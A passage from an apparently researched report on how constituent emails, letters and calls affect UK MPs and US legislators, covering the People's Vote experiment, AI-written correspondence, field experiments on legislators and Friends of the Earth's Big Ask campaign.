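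Watts once made a similar point in a reply to constituents about an RSPB campaign that accused the government of attacking nature. He wrote that the campaign had more to do with engagement than real concern about the policy. *The Guardian* printed the letter the next day. He says the RSPB later boasted at a conference that it had gained 20,000 Twitter followers in a week.

Watts isn't neutral, since the RSPB was attacking his own party's government. But campaigners have raised a similar concern. Stefan Blakiston Moore (2025), in *Questions to ask when using the ‘email to target’ (ETT) tactic*, says that campaigns overuse emails to MPs and should not treat them simply as an engagement tactic. He worked as a senior parliamentary assistant before he ran campaigns for Cats Protection and the Alzheimer's Society. He cites a review by the digital agency More Onion, in which two-thirds of online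 campaign actions asked supporters to email somebody. In 70% of those, or almost half of all the actions, the emails were for MPs. Roth also found campaigners discussing the tension between engaging supporters and influencing Parliament.

MPs' offices use addresses to check that someone is a constituent, so asking for one isn't in itself evidence of list-building. Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, kept the two purposes separate in an October 2026 form, *Invite your MP to ORG's event on AI in immigration* (2026). The group explains there that some MPs also insist on a phone number. Supporters must say whether they want to stay in touch, but they can send the email even if they choose no. The group still gains some new contacts, but only with their agreement. This is only one form, and other organisations may handle contact details differently.

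An organisation can want both new supporters and a new law, and the constituents who send its template email may sincerely want the law whatever the organisation's motives. The criticism is strongest when the MP can't do what the email asks or the government has already done it. If Watts is right about the parking emails, there was no policy left to change, and only the organisation running the campaign could gain from them.

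Jinan Younis (2018), in *Why mass email campaigns are failing to connect MPs, charities*, argues that the people who organise mass emails and petitions are increasingly disconnected from those whose lives the issues affect. Some of the 2006 survey supports this. MPs who were impressed by a campaign about Alzheimer's drugs said that carers had described how the drugs affected the people they looked after. A template can prompt supporters to include such stories, but one that needs only a name and postcode leaves them out.

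### The campaigners' defence

Best for Britain, a campaign group with its own email tool, Hey-MP.uk, makes the fullest case for sending MPs large numbers of emails. It says MPs of all parties have told it that they consider these messages when deciding how to vote. According to the group, dozens of emails strengthen the resolve of MPs who agree and give them proof of local support to show colleagues. MPs who disagree may reconsider, and can no longer claim that their constituents don't care. It adds that MPs discuss these emails with each other in corridors and on WhatsApp, so a campaign that reaches many of them seems bigger to each one.

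The claim about MPs who agree is the best supported, because it is almost exactly what 60% of MPs said in 2006. The claim about opponents has much less support, because none of the surveys had a separate question about them. An MP with 200 emails on a subject probably can't say that nobody cares, but she can say that a campaign group organised them. Best for Britain's private feedback from MPs is hard to weigh. MPs have good reason to be polite to a group that can send them thousands of emails, and the group has a reason to repeat the encouraging comments, since its tool depends on people believing that their messages count.

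A standard reply is weak evidence that an email campaign is large, and no evidence that it is working. In 2006, 71% of MPs said they sent a standard reply to emails with identical text, at a time when most got only a handful of campaign emails a day. Best for Britain goes too far when it tells supporters that a generic reply can be "a very good sign" because it probably means the MP has received too many messages to answer individually. The group also says that MPs notice the number of emails even when they don't answer, so supporters who treat both silence and a generic reply as encouraging would find it hard to tell when a campaign is failing.

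Campaigners have a fairer complaint that personal messages sometimes get standard replies. In a survey of its members, the online campaign group 38 Degrees (2014) quoted someone who had written to an MP about NHS privatisation because their father had leukaemia and needed blood transfusions. The reply was a standard letter that didn't mention him. In the same survey, 52% of members said that contacting their MP online hadn't helped them understand Parliament better, while 33% said it had. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the case is believable because an office that expects template emails can easily mistake a personal message for one. Blakiston Moore warns that even personalised emails on national issues may end up in a batch with others that make similar points.

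When he was an MP, Tim Loughton singled out 38 Degrees, calling its identical emails increasingly counter-productive. He said that some people hadn't even replaced the words "insert name of MP" at the top. He didn't say whether the emails had ever made him less likely to support a cause, or only less willing to reply.

Some of the companies that sell the tools now concede part of the argument. In *What’s the future of digital advocacy?*, Jess Day (2025), writing for More Onion, whose platform delivers thousands of campaign emails every week, says that volume alone "is no longer enough". She says a sudden flood of emails could once get MPs to ask questions, contact party leaders and attend debates. It could also infuriate them, and a health minister, Simon Burns, called the senders "zombie-like". MPs now expect these floods and have better systems to handle them. Day's evidence for the early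 successes is mostly anecdotal. She has little commercial reason to play down a product her company sells, though she might have one if the company hopes to sell a better product.

Day suggests sending MPs a regular digest of constituents' messages, or a printed open letter that a local campaigner delivers by hand. Roth has tried a more modest change, helping a campaigning platform test a new email layout. The feedback was that the new layout was slightly easier to process and answer. One MP's office also sent unsolicited advice on improving it further.

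## How many supporters write when asked, and what does their effort tell an MP?

In July 2019 the People's Vote campaign emailed tens of thousands of its supporters and asked them to write to their MPs. About one in 28 did so within a week, which gave each targeted MP nine or ten extra emails on average. It is harder to tell what MPs learned from those emails. An email that takes a minute to send is weak evidence of how much the sender cares, and with AI a long, original-looking letter now takes almost as little effort.

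### The People's Vote experiment

Politicians from several parties set up the People's Vote campaign in 2018 to win a second referendum on Brexit. The Commons rejected the idea by 27 votes in March 2019 and by 12 votes in April, so by the summer the campaign needed only about seven MPs to change sides. Its website had a "Write to your MP" tool.

In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues tested whether asking supporters to use the tool made a difference. The sample was 119,362 supporters who hadn't yet used it and lived in 346 constituencies whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. The campaign randomly divided them into five equal groups and left one uncontacted as a control.

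The other four groups got versions of a short email that mentioned a march of more than a million people and asked, "Will you email your MP today?" One version added that the supporter's own MP had not supported a second referendum in the last debate. Another stressed urgency by adding that when Parliament returned in September, only 59 days would be left before the UK was due to leave the EU. The last version included both points.

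| Email from the campaign | Supporters | Wrote to their MP within 7 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 23,873 | 29 | 0.1% |
| Basic request | 23,871 | 836 | 3.5% |
| Request plus the MP's position | 23,873 | 841 | 3.5% |
| Request plus urgency | 23,871 | 873 | 3.7% |
| Request plus both | 23,872 | 823 | 3.4% |

The paper's headline figures are 3.4% against 0.1%, and 3,344 extra emails. By the counts above, the 3.4% should be 3.5%, because 3.4 percentage points is the difference between the people who got an email and the control group. The 3,344 is also slightly too high. The paper subtracts the control group's 29 emails from the other groups' 3,373, but those groups were together four times as big, so about 116 of their members would have written anyway. That leaves roughly 3,257 extra emails, or 9.4 per MP instead of 9.7.

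The campaign contacted about 276 supporters per constituency to get those nine or ten emails. At the same rate, a group with 50 supporters in a constituency could expect two emails. Supporters sent 94% of the week's emails in the first three days, so a campaign can wait to ask supporters to write until shortly before a vote.

The response of 3.5% is similar to the effect that the researchers cite from an American study of emails asking people to sign petitions, and much larger than the effect of emails on voter turnout. Many supporters probably never opened the message. If half of the supporters opened it, about 7% of those who did wrote to their MP.

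Other campaigns may do worse, because Brexit dominated British politics in 2019 and everyone in the experiment had already signed up to a campaign about it. One of the researchers, Denise Baron, worked for the People's Vote at the time, although the team had published its analysis plan in advance.

### Would they have written anyway?

The campaign could count only the emails sent through its own tool. If its request led people to use the tool instead of writing to their MP some other way, the 3,257 would include messages that MPs would have received anyway.

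To check whether people were using the campaign's tool instead of WriteToThem, the researchers looked at WriteToThem's daily traffic and found no visible change during the experiment. Over the first three days, people in the sample sent an average of 1,066 emails a day through the campaign's tool, more than WriteToThem's usual daily total for all subjects. Even when the researchers assumed the most substitution, the campaign's email raised the rate of writing by about one percentage point.

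This check is weaker than it looks, because WriteToThem carries only a tiny share of emails to MPs. Someone who would otherwise have written from an ordinary email account wouldn't show up in its traffic. But European surveys cited in the paper give another reason to think that most of the emails were new. About 17% of people in the UK said they had contacted their MP in the past year, which is about 0.3% a week. People's Vote supporters were surely more active than average, but they would have had to be about ten times as active for their normal letter-writing to match the response to the campaign's email.

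Another 220 people used the tool that week, and the campaign couldn't match them to anyone in the experiment. Even if all 220 had been in the control group, that group's rate would have been only 1%.

### Naming the MP and stressing the deadline

Neither addition to the email made a detectable difference on average. In *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops*, a summary for the London School of Economics, Baron, Foos and colleagues conclude that being asked mattered more than how the campaign asked.

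The researchers had expected supporters to write more often when they learned that their MP disagreed with them. Many supporters would not have known this already. In a national survey, 36% of people said they didn't know their MP's position on Brexit, and among those in Conservative seats who thought they did, only a third were right.

As expected, past donors, about a quarter of the sample, were more likely to write if the email stated their MP's position. People who had never donated seemed slightly less likely to, though this could be chance. The researchers suggest that committed supporters want to challenge an opponent, whereas others feel awkward about it. They looked at donors separately only after the main result had surprised them, but the difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A campaign could reasonably try different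 emails on donors and non-donors.

Urgency didn't help with either group, probably because anyone on an anti-Brexit mailing list in July 2019 already knew the date.

The emails also worked better in constituencies with more Leave voters. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues point out that this could mislead MPs. A larger share of local People's Vote supporters would have contacted their MP in a strongly Leave area than in a Remain area, although these supporters were a smaller minority in the Leave area.

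The experiment measured only whether supporters sent emails, not whether MPs read them, how MPs replied or whether any MPs changed their position. There was no second referendum, but the outcome alone couldn't show whether the emails had an effect, even if a vote had succeeded.

### What effort tells an MP

An MP can't directly see how much a constituent cares about an issue, but can estimate it from the effort the constituent made. Economists call such effort a signal. People usually act only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so those who don't care much are unlikely to do something that takes a lot of it.

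Suppose four constituents are willing to spend 2, 10, 40 and 90 minutes on AI safety. If a campaign offers a template email that takes one minute, all four may send it, and the MP learns only that each was willing to spend a minute. If writing takes half an hour, only the last two will do it. The MP gets half as many messages but learns that each sender was willing to spend half an hour on the issue.

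More than 96% of the supporters who got the People's Vote campaign's email didn't write to their MP, even though the tool made it easy. So sending a template email sets someone apart from most of the mailing list, even if only because they opened the message and had a minute to spare.

The results also show that an MP can conclude little from silence. Nobody had asked the control group to write. About 6,000 of its members had given the campaign money, which is a fairly good sign that they cared about Brexit, but only 29 people in the whole group, donors or not, used the tool that week.

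Effort is also a poor measure of concern when some people find writing harder than others. A retired lawyer can write a good letter in 20 minutes. A care worker on night shifts who struggles with written English might need a whole evening, and may send nothing despite caring more. In *The end to governing in prose*, Loosemore (2026) makes this point about benefit claims, appeals and complaints, where public services assume that the effort of making a claim is a rough guide to sincerity and need. He says this is often entirely false. MPs risk mistaking confidence and free time for strength of feeling, especially as campaign messages come disproportionately from better-off areas.

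### When volume wins

Many weak signals can add up to as much as a few strong ones. If an MP gets 300 template emails about AI safety and 2% of the senders will decide their vote on the issue, the MP has heard from six such voters. An MP who gets 20 personal letters, 30% of them from such voters, has also heard from six. These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and different percentages would change the comparison.

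| Template emails | Share whose vote depends on the issue | Personal letters | Share whose vote depends on the issue | Voters among email senders | Voters among letter writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 20 | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| 300 | 5% | 20 | 30% | 15 | 6 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 20 | 30% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 300 | 2% | 20 | 60% | 6 | 12 |
| 300 | 2% | 5 | 30% | 6 | 1.5 |

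In the first row, a letter writer is 15 times as likely as an email sender to vote on the issue. The template therefore brings in more of these voters if it produces more than 15 emails for every letter the campaign could have had instead. If the true ratio is 5 to 1, more than five emails per letter is enough.

At the People's Vote's response rate, most campaigns couldn't get near 300 emails in one constituency, because they would need to contact about 8,500 supporters there. A campaign with 276 supporters per constituency, as the People's Vote had, could get ten template emails sent to each MP or ask the same people to write letters instead. If asking for letters halved the response, the five letters would be a much stronger signal than the ten emails. If it cut the response to a twentieth, at least half of MPs would hear from nobody. WriteToThem warns campaigners to expect a drop but gives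 no figure, and the People's Vote experiment didn't measure one. A campaign could find out fairly easily by asking a random half of its supporters for letters and the other half for template emails.

The table also treats the email senders and the letter writers as different people, but they may overlap, because someone who cares enough to write a letter will probably click a button too. The six committed voters among the 300 email senders could be the same six who would have written letters. The campaign would then have reached the same voters either way, but the MP would have a much better chance of spotting them if they wrote letters.

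Six voters will rarely decide an election, so an MP has more reason to pay attention if each writer stands for others who feel the same but haven't written. People who write unprompted may be more likely to stand for others in this way. A campaign that emails everyone on its list has already asked most of its local supporters, so those who respond may be a large share of all who would ever write.

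An MP can also learn about constituents' reasons and experiences, as well as their votes. The MP may find 20 different reasons or experiences in 20 personal letters, but only one argument in 300 template emails. An MP who already agrees with the campaign may still prefer the 300 emails.

### Asking for a little more effort

Some campaigns ask supporters to add something to a template, hoping to get many messages and still send a stronger signal. The Climate Coalition did this with its personal sentence. Harper thought this was a good balance because it made each email personal but left the campaign easy to recognise.

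WriteToThem recommends going further and giving supporters "prompts, not paragraphs", meaning bullet points to write around. It suggests asking supporters to explain in a couple of sentences why the issue matters to them, check whether their MP has ever raised it in Parliament, and look for something they have in common with the MP. It also suggests adding a local statistic. In its example, a constituent tells the MP that 33.3% of children in the constituency live in poverty, almost twice the national figure.

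If the campaign's software fills in the local child poverty rate, the sender has made no extra effort, so the MP can't tell from the figure how much that person cares. The figure may still be useful, because the MP might not have known it. A sentence about the sender's own life, by contrast, takes a minute or two to write and usually contains something the MP couldn't get from the campaign.

A campaign also has to decide whether to require the sentence. Requiring it will put some people off. If it is optional, the office gets the full count and can see which senders did more, but most people may leave the box empty. Making it optional seems better if the campaign needs a large number of emails, and requiring it seems better if a sceptical MP has already discounted the campaign's emails.

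Personalising a template email doesn't help if staff recognise the template and file the email before they reach the personal part. Putting the supporter's own words in the subject line or opening sentence would reduce that risk.

### When AI does the writing

Until recently, a letter in a constituent's own words was fairly good evidence that someone had spent time on it. Identical wording also made organised campaigns easy to spot. In 2017, for example, the US communications regulator received 21.7 million comments about internet rules, many from organised campaigns or automated scripts. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of them.

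Language models can produce a different text each time. In June 2025 the economist Richard Murphy published a ChatGPT prompt for his readers in Tax Research UK's *AI, and letters to your MP*. Readers add their name and address and paste in one of his blog posts, and ChatGPT identifies their MP and turns the post into a letter. Murphy said one of the prompt's "great strengths" was that it would never produce identical letters.

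Murphy's own sample letter, to his MP, Charlotte Cane, was about household debt. It lists eight concerns and asks her to do five things, including putting down a question in the Commons and working with a cross-party group on poverty. Murphy admitted he hadn't checked that the group existed. Apart from his name and address, the letter contains nothing about him or anyone he knows. It looks individually written but has much the same content as a template email, and its five requests make it harder to answer.

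AI-written letters also make other people's letters less convincing. Suppose the 20 personal letters in the earlier example arrive with 80 AI-written ones, and only 2% of the people who sent the AI-written letters will vote on the issue. If staff can't tell the two kinds apart, they have 100 letters, of which seven or eight come from committed voters. The chance that any one letter comes from such a voter falls from 30% to about 8%, so the people who spent an evening writing lose most of the benefit.

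The 2% may be unfair to people who use AI. Someone with dyslexia or limited English may care a great deal about an issue but need AI's help to write about it.

### Could legislators tell?

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, an early language model, and describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and health care. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3 to write more, then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, some written by students and some by the model.

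Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health, and about four points lower for AI on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few emails contained mistakes that revealed AI had written them, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father. Some legislators also said their districts were small enough for them to recognise a made-up name.

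A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email. The experiment is also now mainly of historical interest, because current models rarely make that kind of mistake. Its senders were fictitious, whereas Murphy's readers are real constituents whose addresses will pass an MP's checks.

Kreps and Kriner hoped software would help, and cited detectors that were close to 90% accurate. At that rate, an office would misjudge about one letter in ten. Even a perfect detector would show only how someone wrote a letter, and an MP who ignored every letter it flagged would also ignore the constituent with dyslexia.

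### How much AI-written mail do UK MPs get?

Nobody knows how many emails to MPs contain AI-generated text. The only figure is one staff member's guess that half the emails to an MP's office do, and Davey's account shows why it is hard to interpret. Davey blames AI for a surge in correspondence, but the campaign emails she describes came from people who clicked a button, filled in a web form or pasted in a block of text, and campaigns were producing emails like these long before ChatGPT.

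MPs' mail was also growing for other reasons. Ben Lake told Lilly that "Covid changed everything", and that the extra casework never went away. In PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*, Estelle Warhurst says people increasingly turn to MPs because services such as advice centres have been cut. These reasons explain casework better than campaign emails, but they make it risky to attribute the whole increase to AI.

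Other parts of government provide somewhat better evidence. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for surges in requests that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI. It started with 2,288 services in 12 countries and ended with 84 cases. The British cases include consultations on councils' local plans, where residents comment on proposed development. In almost all 84 cases, people seemed to be using AI to write the text and doing the rest themselves.

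Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges, and only some of those they charted began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their method would also miss a service where AI use was common but nobody had remarked on it.

Public bodies have noticed a change in the content of freedom of information requests as well as their number. According to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, staff say that AI-written requests can be very long and repetitive, and that it can be harder to work out what the person wants. If letters to MPs are changing in the same way, MPs will need longer to answer each one and will learn less from it about the sender.

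mySociety expects the number of messages to become a less reliable sign of strength of feeling as more people use AI. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) lists letters to elected representatives among the activities that used to be limited by the time and expertise they required. It warns that overloaded organisations may respond by creating new obstacles without thinking about whom they exclude.

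An MP's office could give more weight to things AI can't easily do for a constituent, such as coming to a surgery or answering questions on the phone. That would restore some of the lost signal, because a person who has thought about AI safety can explain why it worries them, while someone who only pasted in a blog post may struggle to. But people who work long hours, can't travel or find such conversations difficult would then have a harder time getting their MP's attention.

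## Does contact from constituents change what legislators do?

In two American experiments, a handful of emails or phone calls from constituents made state legislators 12 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. Nobody appears to have tested this on MPs, whose parties usually tell them how to vote. The strongest British case is Friends of the Earth's campaign for the Climate Change Act 2008, but ministers were under so much other pressure to legislate that it is hard to say what the letters contributed.

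### Why votes that follow letters prove little

MPs who receive letters from a campaign may be more likely to vote its way even if the letters have no effect, because campaigns usually target MPs they might win over, on causes that are already fairly popular. Suppose a campaign writes to 50 MPs who lean its way and not to 50 who don't, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second vote for the bill. The MPs who got letters were four times as likely to support it, but the votes could have been the same if none of them had opened a letter. Constituents also tend to write when an issue is in the news, so MPs may be reacting to the news rather than to the letters.

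*Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015), by a former Missouri state senator, found that campaign donations had no statistically significant effect on whether bills passed, whereas contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. The contact may have helped bills pass, but people may also have written most about bills that were popular enough to pass anyway.

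*Talking to Congress*, a review of American research written for an AI safety project, gives the example of a 1985 bill to clean up hazardous waste. After the House of Representatives replaced a strong version with a much weaker one, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, got its supporters to press their representatives in more than 200 districts. After five months, a stronger bill passed by 391 votes to 33. But the House had passed a similar bill by 323 to 53 the year before, so many of those representatives may have needed little persuading.

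Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators hear from their constituents, as the audit studies of reply rates do.

### Emails in New Hampshire, phone calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, published the first of these experiments in 2009, which was part of a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023), emails from constituents raised legislators' support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

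The campaign sent each targeted legislator only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence for people deciding whether to write. Such a large effect from so few emails is more plausible because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Bergan's paper doesn't specify whether the emails used a template, but most of them probably did, according to the review. If so, template emails can change votes, at least where legislators seldom get any.

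The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have a policy on bullying. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang constituents, told them about Matt Epling, a teenager who killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office for free. Anyone who accepted was supposed to give their name and urge the legislator to support the bill.

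In an experiment with state legislators, those assigned to receive calls from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill in question. Receiving 65 calls didn't seem to have more effect than receiving 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little about most issues that a few calls may be enough. But the experiment was too small to compare the two numbers of calls reliably, so a campaign shouldn't conclude that it can stop at 22.

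Even the main estimate is imprecise, because Michigan has only 148 legislators. A simple comparison of two equal groups would have had a margin of error of 11 to 16 points, depending on how one-sided the vote was. Bergan and Cole reduced the uncertainty by grouping similar legislators before assigning them and by allowing for their voting records. The calls probably had an effect, but it could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

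The bill was also well suited to lobbying by constituents. The campaign group did little else to promote it, so the calls had little competition for legislators' attention. Some Republicans opposed it, but the parties had not taken clear positions. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on well-publicised issues that divide the parties.

The firm found the callers by ringing people, whereas most campaigns rely on supporters who have already signed up. Legislators who heard from 22 people about a little-known bill may have assumed that the callers had acted on their own initiative. An MP who gets 22 emails with the same subject line would realise that a campaign had prompted them.

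### Telling legislators what their constituents think

A third experiment gave legislators a fair sample of local opinion, which letters can't provide. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson asked 10,690 people in New Mexico, about 95 per legislator, for their views on the governor's spending plans. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's 112 legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

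The effect may have been larger than Butler and Nickerson reported. Legislators who got the results could have shared them with colleagues who didn't, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the effect. Coppock (2015) reanalysed the votes in *Information Spillovers*, found evidence of such sharing, and estimated that the total effect was about twice the reported size.

One explanation is that legislators often don't know what their constituents want. *Talking to Congress* cites a 1963 study that compared opinion in congressional districts with what their representatives thought it was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.17 for social welfare and 0.19 for foreign affairs. It was 0.63 for civil rights, which nobody in Congress could avoid at the time. So constituents probably have most to tell their representatives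 about subjects that get little attention.

A survey can also show that constituents disagree with the people who commissioned it. Butler and Nickerson's results would have pushed a legislator in one district towards the governor's plans and a legislator in another away from them, whereas nearly all of a campaign's letters take the same side. An MP who knows this should treat 50 letters as much weaker evidence of local opinion than a survey of 95 people. Yet in the 2006 survey of MPs, opinion polls were no more likely than pre-written emails to get the highest consideration. Either MPs underestimate how much a local poll would affect them, or they differ from legislators in New Mexico.

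### Experiments that found nothing

Legislators don't respond to everyone who approaches them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two American states, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about bills or budget items. The lobbying didn't detectably increase legislators' support in any of the four.

In one of these experiments, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 legislators in their offices, and a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same briefing. The staff member's briefing raised the share of legislators who publicly backed a bill by about four percentage points, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect. The campaigner knew the subject and had good contacts in the legislature, so the legislators' main doubt may have been whether an advocate was leaving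 out relevant information.

This is consistent with the Michigan result, because a lobbyist is not a constituent. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made no difference to legislators, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. If that is right, a campaign gains more by getting constituents to speak to their MP than by sending its own briefing.

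*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of American state legislators, found that the number of messages made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues, and that a larger number made them less responsive on obscure ones. The paper's explanation is that an extra email now costs a campaign almost nothing, so legislators rely on whether they trust the source.

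The Michigan bill was fairly obscure, and the calls about it helped. The two results could both be true if legislators trust phone calls more than large numbers of emails. Legislators may also give the survey answer they think is sensible and then vote differently. Where the two results conflict, Bergan and Cole's is better evidence because it comes from a real vote, but it covers only one vote in one state.

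### Does a personal message change more votes than a template?

There seems to be no published experiment comparing the votes of legislators who were sent template emails with those of legislators who were sent personal ones. Most of the evidence comes from what staff say. *Talking to Congress* cites a survey in which 70% of congressional offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to make an undecided member consider acting. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* concludes that identical emails are becoming less effective. *Turning Out the Grassroots*, based on interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, found that email campaigns had a modest effect under rare conditions, and that personal contact still mattered. Like the British survey responses,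 these are opinions from people who have to deal with the emails.

The closest thing to a direct test is a later experiment in which Bergan and two colleagues showed elected local officials in the United States an email from an invented constituent supporting or opposing a higher minimum wage. Some versions added that the writer had read a lot about the subject, and others summarised and cited a study.

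Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer worse on every measure: less informed, less sincere, less committed, less typical of the community and more likely to have sent a form letter. An MP who dismisses an email as a template may therefore be reacting partly to the opinion in it. Citing a study persuaded officials that the writer understood the issue, and worked better than claiming to have read about it. The experiment measured only what officials thought of the writer, so it can't show whether a citation would change a vote.

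### Would it work at Westminster?

MPs probably hear from constituents far more often than Michigan's legislators did, and that is a bigger obstacle to applying the American results to Britain than constituency size. In an office that gets 2,000 emails a month, three or even 22 more are easy to miss. A member of Michigan's lower house represents about 90,000 people, compared with roughly 105,000 in an average British constituency, counting children and others who aren't registered to vote. New Hampshire's three emails were one for every 1,000 people, which would be about 105 in a British constituency. The People's Vote campaign, with a large mailing list and the biggest issue in British politics, got nine or ten per MP.

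Party discipline is a bigger obstacle. Each party has whips, MPs whose job is to get their colleagues to vote with the leadership. An MP who defies them on an important vote may lose a front-bench job or the chance of getting one, and can lose their place in the parliamentary party. In July 2024, Labour suspended seven MPs who had voted against the government over the two-child limit on benefits. Fifty letters from constituents are unlikely to outweigh that risk unless the MP already has serious doubts.

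Letters can still have an effect before the vote. Backbenchers tell whips and ministers what their constituents are complaining about, and a government that fears a rebellion may change its bill to avoid one. People outside the party may not see this happen, and the MP may still vote as instructed. A researcher who counted only votes would then conclude that the letters had no effect.

MPs have more freedom over smaller actions. Whips rarely mind if a backbencher asks a written question or forwards a letter to a minister, and signing an early day motion is usually safe unless the motion attacks the MP's own party. These are the actions a few constituents are most likely to get, though they commit the government to very little.

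Even where constituents can change individual votes, they may not change the result. If calls had the same effect on MPs as on Michigan legislators, a campaign that targeted 60 MPs would gain about seven votes. That would have been just enough to reverse the Commons' 12-vote rejection of a second Brexit referendum in April 2019, but most votes are not nearly that close. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one result takes about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature (plausible range 6,200 to 130,000) and 2.2 million in Congress. Those figures depend on many assumptions and on two experiments about popular-sounding bills, and a comparable estimate for the Commons would be of little use unless it allowed for the whips.

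British researchers could run a similar experiment. *Is lobbying really effective?* (John, 2009) reports a field experiment on how local interest groups try to influence elected representatives in the UK. A campaign that plans to contact only some MPs could choose them at random, then compare what they and the other MPs sign or ask afterwards. It would be wise to use real constituents, given the row over fake ones.

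### Free votes

Parties let MPs vote as they wish on some questions of conscience. Constituents should have their best chance of influencing an MP on these votes, because the MP has no party instruction to follow and may not have a settled view. The MP who looked into tail docking because of constituents' letters had a free vote on it.

The Commons backed the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, on assisted dying, by 55 votes in November 2024 and by 23 in June 2025, so some MPs must have changed sides or stopped abstaining. MPs heard from constituents for and against the bill, but no published study appears to link the letters each MP received to how they voted.

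The two votes would be useful for studying the effect of letters, because each MP's second vote could be compared with their vote seven months earlier. A researcher would need to know how many letters arrived in between and which side they took, but MPs' offices don't collect such figures consistently. The bill had also changed between the votes, and doctors, disability groups and other MPs were trying to influence the result. If an MP switched sides after receiving 300 letters, the letters might have persuaded her, or she might have been persuaded by the same arguments that prompted people to write.

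### The Big Ask

The best-documented British campaign of this kind is the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005 to 2008. The group wanted a law requiring the UK to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3% every year. It planned to get constituents to press their MPs, who would then press their party leaders.

Most of the nearly 200,000 people that Friends of the Earth counts as having spoken to their MPs in fact sent a postcard, according to Carter and Childs in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, the fullest account of the campaign. Campaigns used postcards then much as they use template emails now. The campaign also arranged for constituents to lobby MPs in person, and in autumn 2006 they lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs this way.

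MPs could show their support by signing an early day motion:

| Date | People who had contacted their MP | MPs who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | No figure | Over 200 |
| May 2006 | 100,000 | About 300 |
| 1 September 2006 | No figure | 380 |
| November 2006 | 130,000 | 412 |

The 412 MPs who signed included a majority of those in every party, and the total was the fifth-highest for any early day motion since 1939. The government promised a bill that November, and MPs passed it in October 2008 by 463 votes to three.

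Carter and Childs report that about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign. This is the nearest thing to a British estimate of how much contact it takes to win an MP's support, but it is only the campaigners' impression, and their own figures make it doubtful as a general rule. Over 200 MPs signed within two months of the launch, which would have taken over 40,000 postcards at that rate. Yet at the end of 2005 the campaign was still aiming to sign up 40,000 people by the end of the following year. Many of the early signatories must have needed far fewer than 200 postcards, and some may have needed none.

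The 130,000 people who had written by November 2006 also average about 200 per MP. If the postcards were spread fairly evenly, many MPs who never signed received about as many as those who did. Some of the MPs who didn't sign were ministers, who by convention don't sign early day motions. The figure of 200 may be a reasonable guide to how many postcards it took to persuade a hesitant backbencher, but their effect can't be separated from that of everything else MPs were hearing about climate change that year.

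### Letters or party competition?

Ministers resisted the postcard campaign for more than a year. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, rejected a new law when the campaign began. Her successor, David Miliband, was also unconvinced at first and considered giving each person a carbon allowance instead.

The Conservatives then made it harder for the government to refuse. David Cameron became their leader in December 2005 and used the environment to change the party's image. On 1 September 2006, he appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed it the same day. Miliband said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks, he announced that the government would legislate.

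Carter and Childs call Cameron's support the campaign's "real political coup" and say that Friends of the Earth won it partly by lobbying people close to him. That is a different method from asking constituents to write, but the two may have helped each other. By September, 380 MPs had signed, so Cameron was taking little risk with his own party. Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next prime minister, had told environmental groups to mobilise the public because that would make it easier for the government to act.

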